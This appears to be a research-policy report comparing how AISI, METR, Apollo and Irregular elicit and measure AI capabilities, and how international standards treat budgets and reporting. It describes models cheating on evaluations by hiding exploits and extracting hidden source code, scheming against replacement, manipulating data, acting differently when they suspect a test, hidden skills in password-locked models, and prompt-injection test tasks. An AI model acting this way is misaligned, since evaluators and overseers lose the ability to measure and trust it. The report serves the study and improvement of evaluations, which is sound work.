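METR proposed a check of this kind in March 2024, in its guidelines for drawing out a model's capabilities. A second team would try to improve significantly on an evaluator's results, and someone would compare the evaluator's projections with what agents later achieved. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation using this method or confirmed that failures fell into the categories it used.

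METR, Apollo Research and Irregular test many of the same models as AISI, but for different purposes. METR mainly tests whether a model could act on its own or speed up AI research. Apollo studies whether models deceive people, and Irregular studies hacking.

### What METR asks for

METR aims to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of extra work, without the evaluator doing all of that work. It gives three reasons for not testing the model as is. A thief or an employee could train the model further, and users of a popular model will try far more prompts than any tester can. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the test tasks while keeping most of the underlying skill, and active elicitation makes this less likely to work.

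Testers should begin with at least basic fine-tuning so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and acts as an agent. They should use the best available scaffold and, if they have several versions of the model or agent, the highest-scoring one. They then sort the remaining failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Examples | Treatment in the final test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | A refusal, a bug that cuts off the instructions, an answer submitted unchecked with budget to spare | Repair it and continue or rerun, or count the run as a success |
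| Real | Wrong reasoning about a difficult technical point | Leave it, after a serious attempt to fix it on practice tasks |
| Trade-off | Careful checking that uses up the token budget | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on practice tasks and leave what remains |

Counting spoiled runs as successes is very generous. In the earlier invented example of 160 attempts, 50 of them spoiled by refusals or tool errors, it gives a success rate of 69%, compared with 38% if the spoiled runs count as failures. This suits a test meant to show that a model is safe, because it errs towards overstating the danger. But it works poorly for comparing models, since a model that refuses an impossible task gets credit for solving it.

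METR also treats it as a spurious failure when an agent gives up with plenty of budget left. In AISI's 2025 transcript study, one model refused in about 30% of its runs and several older ones gave up early. METR's rules would have required AISI to fix these faults or count the runs as successes, but AISI reported them and did not change the scores.

METR has a stopping rule, which AISI's checklist lacks. Testers must fix every spurious failure they find on the practice tasks. They can then stop once they have dealt with the five biggest causes of failure, even if new kinds keep appearing. The number five is arbitrary, but an outsider can read the transcripts and check whether the team followed the rule.

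The way a failure is categorised can go out of date. In 2024 METR listed the difficulty of fitting everything from a long task into the model's context as a real limitation. In late 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. If a tester ran that model in a scaffold without compaction, the same failure would be the tester's fault.

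At the end of the evaluation, METR wants the evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. It also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators can't recover the hidden skill, their procedure may also miss skills they don't know about.

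### What METR does

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had people and agents attempt 170 tasks and compared the agents' success with the time people took. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. AISI has the same weakness, with few human timings for its longest hacking tasks.

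The new tasks changed individual scores and also shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which makes growth about 26% faster. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. AISI's hacking trend became about 60% steeper when it raised the token cap, so both evaluators' growth rates depend a good deal on how they set up their tests.

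METR is open about such limits. In January, METR (2026) published a note by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, who complained that people overstate the precision of the measurements. The author also corrected the common belief that a two-hour horizon means an AI can work alone for two hours. The horizon refers to the amount of human work involved, and an agent may finish that work much faster or slower.

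By November, METR had harder tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models' abilities were also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Others call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. AISI's hacking tests have no equivalent of these judgement tasks, because a flag is either right or wrong.

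METR's practice falls short of its guidelines in at least two places. In its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used API access provided by OpenAI and reported no fine-tuning of its own. Skipping fine-tuning probably matters less than it did in 2024, because developers now train their models heavily in tool use and in following instructions. It could still matter for a model deliberately trained to hide a skill.

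The other shortfall is the scaffold. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol in its own ReAct agent, although OpenAI had given it a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticises METR for not testing Codex or Claude Code, and argues that such agents brought much of the practical progress of 2025. AISI found that its plain agent did as well as Claude Code on two benchmarks, which partly supports METR's choice, but this may not hold for long tasks, which are METR's most informative.

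METR has done more than AISI to estimate how capable future models will be. When it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, METR based its judgment of the risk partly on an aggressive extrapolation of the trend in time horizons over the following six months. This builds in a safety margin. At a doubling time of 131 days, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 2.6 in six months, so METR would be checking whether a model with a horizon that much longer would still be safe. METR acknowledged that it couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend, and a margin based on the trend doesn't protect against one.

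### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its ReAct agent. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted secret source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
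| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates are so far apart because a strong model's time horizon depends mostly on the longest tasks, and there are few of those. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of them. Counting those runs as successes pushed the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

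The choice also changes the model's ranking. At 11.3 hours, it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both.

METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but when METR's own test broke down, METR relied partly on the developer's results, which an outside test ought to check.

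METR followed good practice by publishing all three estimates. AISI's reviewers also check its published scores for cheating, but readers can't see how much the reviewers' decisions changed those scores. AISI did publish how often GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat, which METR's post doesn't include.

METR thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how much a model cheats. This conflicts with elicitation, because a prompt that urges the agent to get the highest possible score may bring out more of its skill but may also encourage it to look for loopholes. Testers who compare prompts by score alone could choose the one that produces the most undetected cheating.

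METR had already described increasingly clear examples of cheating in its tasks in June 2025, a year before this test. Later that summer, it had a language model review GPT-5's reasoning, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR decide that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. These checks depend on seeing the model's reasoning and work only as long as that reasoning is honest.

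### Budgets that never level off

Kwa, West and colleagues wrote that they gave models enough tokens for success rates to reach a plateau. That is a stricter rule than AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per hacking task, which AISI knew was too low for the best models. But in a July 2026 note on metrics, METR pointed out that a score at the plateau isn't well defined if success rates never level off. All ten models in AISI's study were still improving on hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, so AISI couldn't simply adopt METR's rule. The rule is much easier to follow on software tasks, where McFadyen and colleagues found that success rates barely rose at large budgets.

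The note covers several measures for curves that keep rising, without recommending one in general. One is the "expenditure horizon", the largest sum at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same amount of money. In this invented example, both work on making a program faster:

| Amount spent | Agent's score | Person's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 50 | 20 |
| $1,000 | 60 | 45 |
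| $5,000 | 67 | 67 |
| $10,000 | 70 | 75 |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $5,000, the budget above which a person becomes the better buy. AISI's capability curves include only the agent's results, so they don't show when an attacker would do better to hire a hacker. Adding human results is expensive, because somebody has to pay people to work on the same task at several budgets. There is also no horizon to measure once the agent does better than the person at every budget.

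A cheaper alternative is to compare the costs of reaching one fixed result. On Irregular's network challenge, the agent cost $965 per success. If an expert would need ten hours at $150 an hour, or $1,500, the agent would cost about two thirds as much. The July note adds that the total should cover everything spent, such as the money for running experiments. For an attacker on a live network, the total would also have to reflect the risk of being noticed during failed attempts, which neither figure includes.

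METR also thinks that testers should ideally tell both people and agents their budget and how they will be scored. An agent that doesn't know when it will be stopped can't plan sensibly, and may use its last tokens on an approach it can't finish.

### Skills and tendencies

Apollo's work on elicitation starts from a concern similar to AISI's. In *We need a Science of Evals* (2024), Apollo argued that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a result, and that the field needed more rigorous methods before anyone based high-stakes decisions on its tests.

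Apollo's researchers have also estimated how much elicitation adds to an agent's skill. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted that by the start of 2026 simple general-purpose agents would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and the best specialised agents would solve 87%. The paper warned that these forecasts might be too low because they left out recent gains from test-time compute. The predicted gap of 33 points was wide. AISI reported in December 2025 that the gap it had measured on SWE-bench had narrowed since late 2024.

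Most of Apollo's best-known tests measure tendencies, such as whether a model will deceive its user. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave agents a goal and let them discover an obstacle to it, such as a plan to replace them. The instructions often also told the agent to achieve its goal at all costs. Five models, including o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, schemed in at least one of the six tests. Some also schemed without that instruction.

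That instruction would be harmless in a test of skill. Suppose p(s) is the chance that a model does something in set-up s. To find out whether the model *can* do it, testers look for the set-up with the highest p(s), and any prompt that gets there is fair. To find out how often the model *will* do it, they need an average over the set-ups people really use, with w(s) as each set-up's share of that use:

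rate in real use = sum of w(s) × p(s) over all set-ups

Suppose 99% of users give a model ordinary instructions, under which it deceives them in 0.1% of runs, and 1% tell it to succeed at all costs, which raises the rate to 20%. The overall rate is then about 0.3%. A test that used only the forceful prompt would show that the model can deceive people, and it would identify the set-up responsible for two thirds of all the deception. But its 20% result would be nearly 70 times too high as an estimate of the model's general tendency. And the harder the testers pushed, the more easily a critic could reply that the model was only following instructions.

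A finding is much stronger if the behaviour persists when the model isn't given a strongly worded goal. In one of Apollo's tests, reported in OpenAI's o1 system card, o1 manipulated data to further its own goal in 19% of runs with a strongly worded goal and 20% without one. AISI's later study of Mythos 5 provides stronger evidence still, because the model kept attacking even after the researchers had added clarifications against doing so.

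One legitimate success in ten attempts can be enough to show that a model has a skill. To measure a tendency, testers need to know how often the behaviour occurs, which takes many runs if it is rare. A model that deceives people in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without doing so once.

Tendency scores can also be too low because models behave better when they suspect a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by Apollo and OpenAI, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained o3 not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned about whether they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so some of the fall may have come from better recognition of tests. Unlike a legitimate success at a hacking task, then,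 a tendency score doesn't give a lower bound, because the prompt can raise it and the model's suspicions can lower it.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Better elicitation in AISI's sense wouldn't solve this, because the hard part is making the test resemble ordinary use closely enough that the model behaves normally.

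### Irregular's private tasks

Irregular tests the same kind of skill as AISI's cyber team. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from late 2025, describes a private set called Atomic Tasks. Each task tests a basic skill, such as cryptographic analysis or taking apart a network protocol, and experts design the tasks to avoid overlap with public challenges. Irregular builds the hard ones with its own framework, SOLVE, and they can require an agent to chain several vulnerabilities. A separate suite, CyScenarioBench, tests longer attacks. Irregular found that models wrote good individual commands in these attacks but were poor at strategy.

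On the hard Atomic Tasks, the most capable models available at each date averaged close to zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular kept the tasks fixed but changed its scaffolds between dates, and it attributes the rise to better reasoning, training data and scaffolds.

The published averages don't show how much each of these contributed. Running an old model in the new scaffold would help separate them. For example, if an old model scored 2% in the old scaffold and 25% in the new one, and a new model scored 60% in the new scaffold, the scaffold would account for 23 of the 58 points gained. US AISI and UK AISI did something like this in 2024 when they reran their reference models for the o1 report. Irregular's curve reasonably shows what attackers with up-to-date agents could do at each date, but it is a poor measure of progress in the models alone.

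Irregular has published the method behind CyScenarioBench, but it keeps its test environments private and shares only overall results. This protects the tasks from leaking into training data, but it also means outsiders cannot check the scoring. The same is true of most of AISI's hacking tasks.

Irregular also gives more weight to real-world evidence than AISI's test reports do. It cites the GTG-1002 hacking campaign, in which attackers used a model for much of the work but people chose the targets and checked the results. A real attack shows that a model's skills are useful against real defences, but it does not show how often similar attempts fail. Irregular's measure of cost per success accounts for failed attempts, but only on its own tasks.

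Irregular and AISI now use more similar methods than before. Their joint study of compute found the same general result with two private sets of tasks and two set-ups, which is better evidence than a result from only one of each.

### Independence from developers, and from one another

All four bodies need developers' cooperation to test models before release, and the terms can limit what they publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

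Closer access has brought more secrecy. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that outsiders can examine material the company can't publish and then share their conclusions. It adds that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

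In the first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. This is better than redacting silently, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. A test run through an ordinary API reveals less about the model, but other people can repeat it.

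METR says it also accepts model access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI. Irregular is a private company, and AI developers have cited its tests in their reports on new models. AISI is publicly funded, which makes it the most financially independent of the four, but it answers to a government that also wants good relations with AI companies.

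The evaluators aren't fully independent of one another. METR lists AISI as a partner, Irregular has published with AISI, and both METR and Apollo use Inspect, so agreement among the four is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent evaluators would be.

### The four bodies side by side

For AISI and METR, the table lists what they ask for separately from what they have done. For Apollo and Irregular, it lists only what they have done. "Not stated" means that the works discussed above do not specify the point.

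| | AISI asks for | AISI's practice | METR asks for | METR's practice | Apollo's practice | Irregular's practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Not in its 2025 checklist | Often lacks the access | At least basic | None reported for GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Not stated |
| Agent tuned to each model | Fix clear faults, try many prompts | Varies; often one agent for all | Best scaffold available | Own ReAct agent | Not stated | Scaffolds change over time |
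| Safeguards off | Yes, since 2024 | Yes, in major cyber tests | Refusals fixed or counted as successes | "Railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Not stated |
| Budget | Large, and several sizes | 2.5 to 100 million tokens | No runs cut short by wrong limits | Plateau rule in 2025; not stated for GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Up to 1,000 turns in 2026 study |
| Repeated attempts | Choose the analysis in advance | Usually 5 or 10 per task | Investigate very uneven results | Yes; number not stated for GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, to measure rates | Yes, to measure cost per success |
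| Transcript review | Search for faults | People check published scores | Read every run short of full marks | AI review of GPT-5's reasoning | Yes, including reasoning | Not stated |
| Cheating | Check whether scores are valid | No known successful cheat in scores | Look for gaming and memorised answers | Counted as failure; alternatives published | Can be the behaviour under test | Not stated |
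| Model's reasoning | Not stated | Depends on the model | Not stated | Raw reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol | Raw reasoning in work with OpenAI | Not stated |
| Published limits | Report failed experiments internally | Calls scores lower bounds | List all red flags | Called GPT-5.6 Sol's scores unreliable | Warns that models notice tests | Says scaffolds affected the trend |
| Safety margin | Developers should leave one | None added to scores | Yes, with a declaration that it is enough | Six-month projection in 2025 | Not stated | Not stated |

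AISI asks more of researchers than METR does when they design experiments. Its checklist includes choosing the analysis in advance, running a pilot and recording ideas that failed, while METR concentrates on which failures to fix. AISI has also published much more about how scores change with the budget. METR asks for more on fine-tuning, written explanations of failures and the declarations at the end, though its own reports don't always meet that standard.

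Some of these differences come from how much access each evaluator has to the models. AISI, for example, often can't fine-tune the models it tests. METR could read raw reasoning, which let it look for deliberate underperformance in a way that an evaluator who sees only the model's visible messages can't.

Most of the remaining differences come from the organisations' purposes. METR wants to know whether a model or its near successor could become dangerous, so its assessment should include a projection six months ahead. AISI often reports what a particular model can do now, and adding a margin to that score would make it harder to compare with other models' scores. The margin should be applied when deciding what to do with the score, as in AISI's template for safety cases, which includes it in the threshold.

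AISI has no stopping rule or closing declaration, and neither access nor purpose explains why. With each major result, AISI could state which causes of failure it had fixed, which remained, and whether it knew of an easy way to raise the score. This would not require deeper access to the model or reveal a task.

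## Standards shared between governments

AISI could add a closing declaration to its own results, but readers could more easily compare results from different countries if every government tester used the same one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is one body that could write a rule requiring this. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

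The Network runs joint tests and publishes advice, and each member decides how much of the advice to follow. It can't force a company to hand over a model or make an evaluator publish a token budget. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Network cites, goes further by requiring evidence that evaluations are valid and reproducible. Voluntary advice can gain force later as other bodies start to rely on it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a response to American draft guidance, points out that evaluation results increasingly feed into credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance.

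AISI has a lot of influence on these shared standards. It led the hacking half of the Network's joint exercise on agents, and the Network's guidance refers readers to AISI's publications on elicitation, large token budgets and transcripts. This spreads good methods quickly, but when two members agree, both may be relying on AISI's judgement.

### The joint exercise on agents

AISI announced the exercise in July 2025. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the US, although the hacking tests used an American version of Cybench. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the aim was to learn how to test agents, and that the scores mattered less.

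Singapore led the other half, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly malicious. In others, a harmless task led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. An agent passed if it behaved safely. The larger model's pass rate averaged 46% and the smaller one's 23%, with one run per language.

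These scores partly measure skill. On some harmless but badly specified tasks, an agent failed if it couldn't use its tools, just as it would for leaking a password. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. Some agents also passed because they treated a hidden instruction as ordinary text, which may reflect how the testers planted the instruction more than how cautious the agents were.

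Singapore ran the main tests centrally, so differences between countries came mainly from translation and the human labels. Some annotators forced unclear cases into pass or fail, while others more readily marked them as impossible to judge. Language models that graded the same runs disagreed with the human labels in 15–41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing before the test on what counts as a pass for each ambiguous task.

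### Changing one setting at a time

In the hacking half of the exercise, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, E and F, on the 40 Cybench challenges and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. All three started with the same baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a command line and a Python tool. Each then changed different settings, so the exercise was designed to compare settings more than sites. Measuring how much a score depends on who runs the test would require every site to run the same settings independently.

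| Setting | What the testers tried | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token limit | 2.5 and 5 million | Almost no gain from the higher limit |
| Temperature (how random the model's word choices are) | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high settings; F hardly changed |
| Prompt | Two versions with extra reasoning instructions | No clear effect |
| Tools | No Python tool, or no command-line tools | No clear effect on success, but higher token use |
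| Attempts | Up to 10 per task | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |

The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any of these settings, which surprised the researchers. But the changes to the settings were mostly mild. When the testers removed the Python tool, for example, they left Python installed, and the agents ran it from the command line. The results therefore don't show that scaffolds are unimportant, since a test of a very different agent, or of one with no Python at all, might have produced different results.

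The same temperature setting can affect two models differently. Unlike Model E, Model F had limits that stopped it from choosing very unlikely words, so E could behave more erratically at the same temperature. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, E sent about 142% more distinct tool commands, but its average score fell by 39%. To repeat the test, another team would need to know about any such limits as well as the temperature.

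Five attempts per task may be enough to estimate an average score, but more attempts help to find rare successes. On 57% of the Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, and Model E did so on 49%. Seah and colleagues therefore suggest that future exercises consider pass@k.

Some failures came from faults in the test setup rather than from the models. In one task, the agents needed a file from the internet but couldn't reach the site, although the testers could open the file in an ordinary browser. Both models failed all ten attempts. In another, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. An automated scan of the Intercode transcripts flagged trouble with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest tasks and in very few of the easy ones. Many of those hard tasks had other solutions, but the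 missing connection may have made them harder.

### What the Network advises

In July 2026 the Network's members met in Seoul, alongside industry and civil society groups. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members also completed the Network's first guidance document. The guidance covers automatically graded tests and is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks.

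The guidance addresses a recurring conflict in AISI's work between treating models alike and getting the best out of each one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always grade every model's answers in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their purpose. They should hold everything else constant when testing whether a particular prompt works better for one model, but may need to adapt the prompt to the model when testing what it can do.

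This rule is sensible, but it brings back the problem from the 2024 Sonnet tests, where the agent suited some models better than others. Evaluators with enough resources should publish each model's scores with both the common prompt and a prompt written for that model.

The Network also asks evaluators to record the exact model version, the company running the model, the reasoning effort and whether the safeguards were on. The company matters because different hosts may run the same model with a shorter context window or lower numerical precision, which can make it less capable. Evaluators should therefore compare a few early results with the developer's published scores and look into large differences, which could come from a hosting fault that improving the scaffold wouldn't fix.

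The document says that much of its advice still applies to agents, but it refers readers to other texts for scaffold design, sandbox set-up and agent reliability. These include METR's example protocol and NIST AI 800-2, which is American draft guidance.

### The American draft

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released an initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance for testing language models and agent systems, written by CAISI, part of NIST. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and the Network's July document still cited the initial draft.

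According to The Box Commons, the draft treats the scaffold as a test setting and covers limits on tokens, time and cost, as well as rules for stopping an agent. That would fill an important gap in the Network's document. It would also improve on common practice, since most published tests don't state a token budget.

The draft isn't a settled consensus, though, and CAISI asked readers which of the draft's practices were established and which were only emerging. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) brought up research on agent reliability. An average score can hide differences in reliability. An agent that solves the same half of the tasks every time and one that solves every task half the time both average 50%, but they pose quite different risks.

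American guidance has since expanded to other subjects. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity and strengthening containment before restarting an agent, both of which AISI did after its July incident. On 24 November the centre at NIST, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, released a further draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which was open for comment until 22 February. The Network's July document had left out uplift studies, which measure how much AI adds to what a person could do without it.

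AISI has also begun work on standards for frontier AI developers. Its post of 12 October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, sets out which technical practices AISI thinks developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry and others to develop them. This work could also eventually help outside testers, who depend on developers for access and advice.

### Agreed and still open

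The Network published a post on consensus and open questions in February, and the July document turns much of that agreement into instructions. Evaluators should tune the agent on different tasks from the ones they score, keep full logs, report uncertainty, check automated graders against human judgment, and read transcripts. These practices are not very controversial, but a new institute can work from the list and readers can check evaluations against it.

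The Network hasn't decided whether a version of a test that uses less computation counts as good practice, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. Such an evaluator might reasonably choose to test an agent on 20 tasks with a large budget rather than 100 with a small one, but the Network's guidance doesn't cover which is better.

Members also have no reliable way to avoid unintended refusals, or to measure how often a model suspects it is being tested but does not write this down. They have not yet written joint guidance specifically on agents, although in Seoul they discussed the difficulties of testing them.

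### Low ability or a small budget?

A useful check on any reporting standard is whether it lets a reader distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. In this invented example, two models both score 10% on the same hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt:

| Tokens per attempt | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 million | 10% | 4% |
| 1.25 million | 10% | 7% |
| 2.5 million | 10% | 10% |

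Model X has stopped improving. Model Y gains three points each time the token budget doubles, so it might reach about 23% with 50 million tokens. If the evaluators publish only the last row, the two models look the same.

A report that follows the Network's document could easily contain only the last row. The document calls for evaluators to record all relevant settings, which should include the token limit, but its examples don't include one, and it doesn't call for scores at several budgets. If evaluators had to state the budget, readers could more easily notice that 2.5 million tokens is small by current standards, but they still couldn't tell which model was Y.

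The evaluators could fill in the missing rows from the runs they already have, as Seah and colleagues did. Their results also show that a simpler figure, the share of failures that ended at the token limit, can wrongly suggest that the budget was too small. On Cybench, Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, but doubling the limit hardly helped because E was mostly repeating itself. In 55% of its baseline attempts, it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next.

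Model F ran out of tokens in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts. It usually gave up long before the limit, using a tool the testers had provided for quitting. A flat curve is less informative for an agent like this, since extra tokens can't help once it has stopped. Removing the tool and telling the agent to continue would be a better test. Under METR's guidelines, many of these early exits would count as faults to fix.

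To answer the question for agents, evaluators would therefore have to publish scores at several budgets, and the share of failures in which the agent reached the budget limit, gave up, refused or was in a broken environment. They would also need to retry some of the hardest tasks with a much larger budget.

A shared standard should require those figures without fixing the token budget. In January 2026, Seah and colleagues reported that both models they tested had little to gain beyond 1 million tokens. By March, AISI had reported that newer models solved some tasks only after 10 million.
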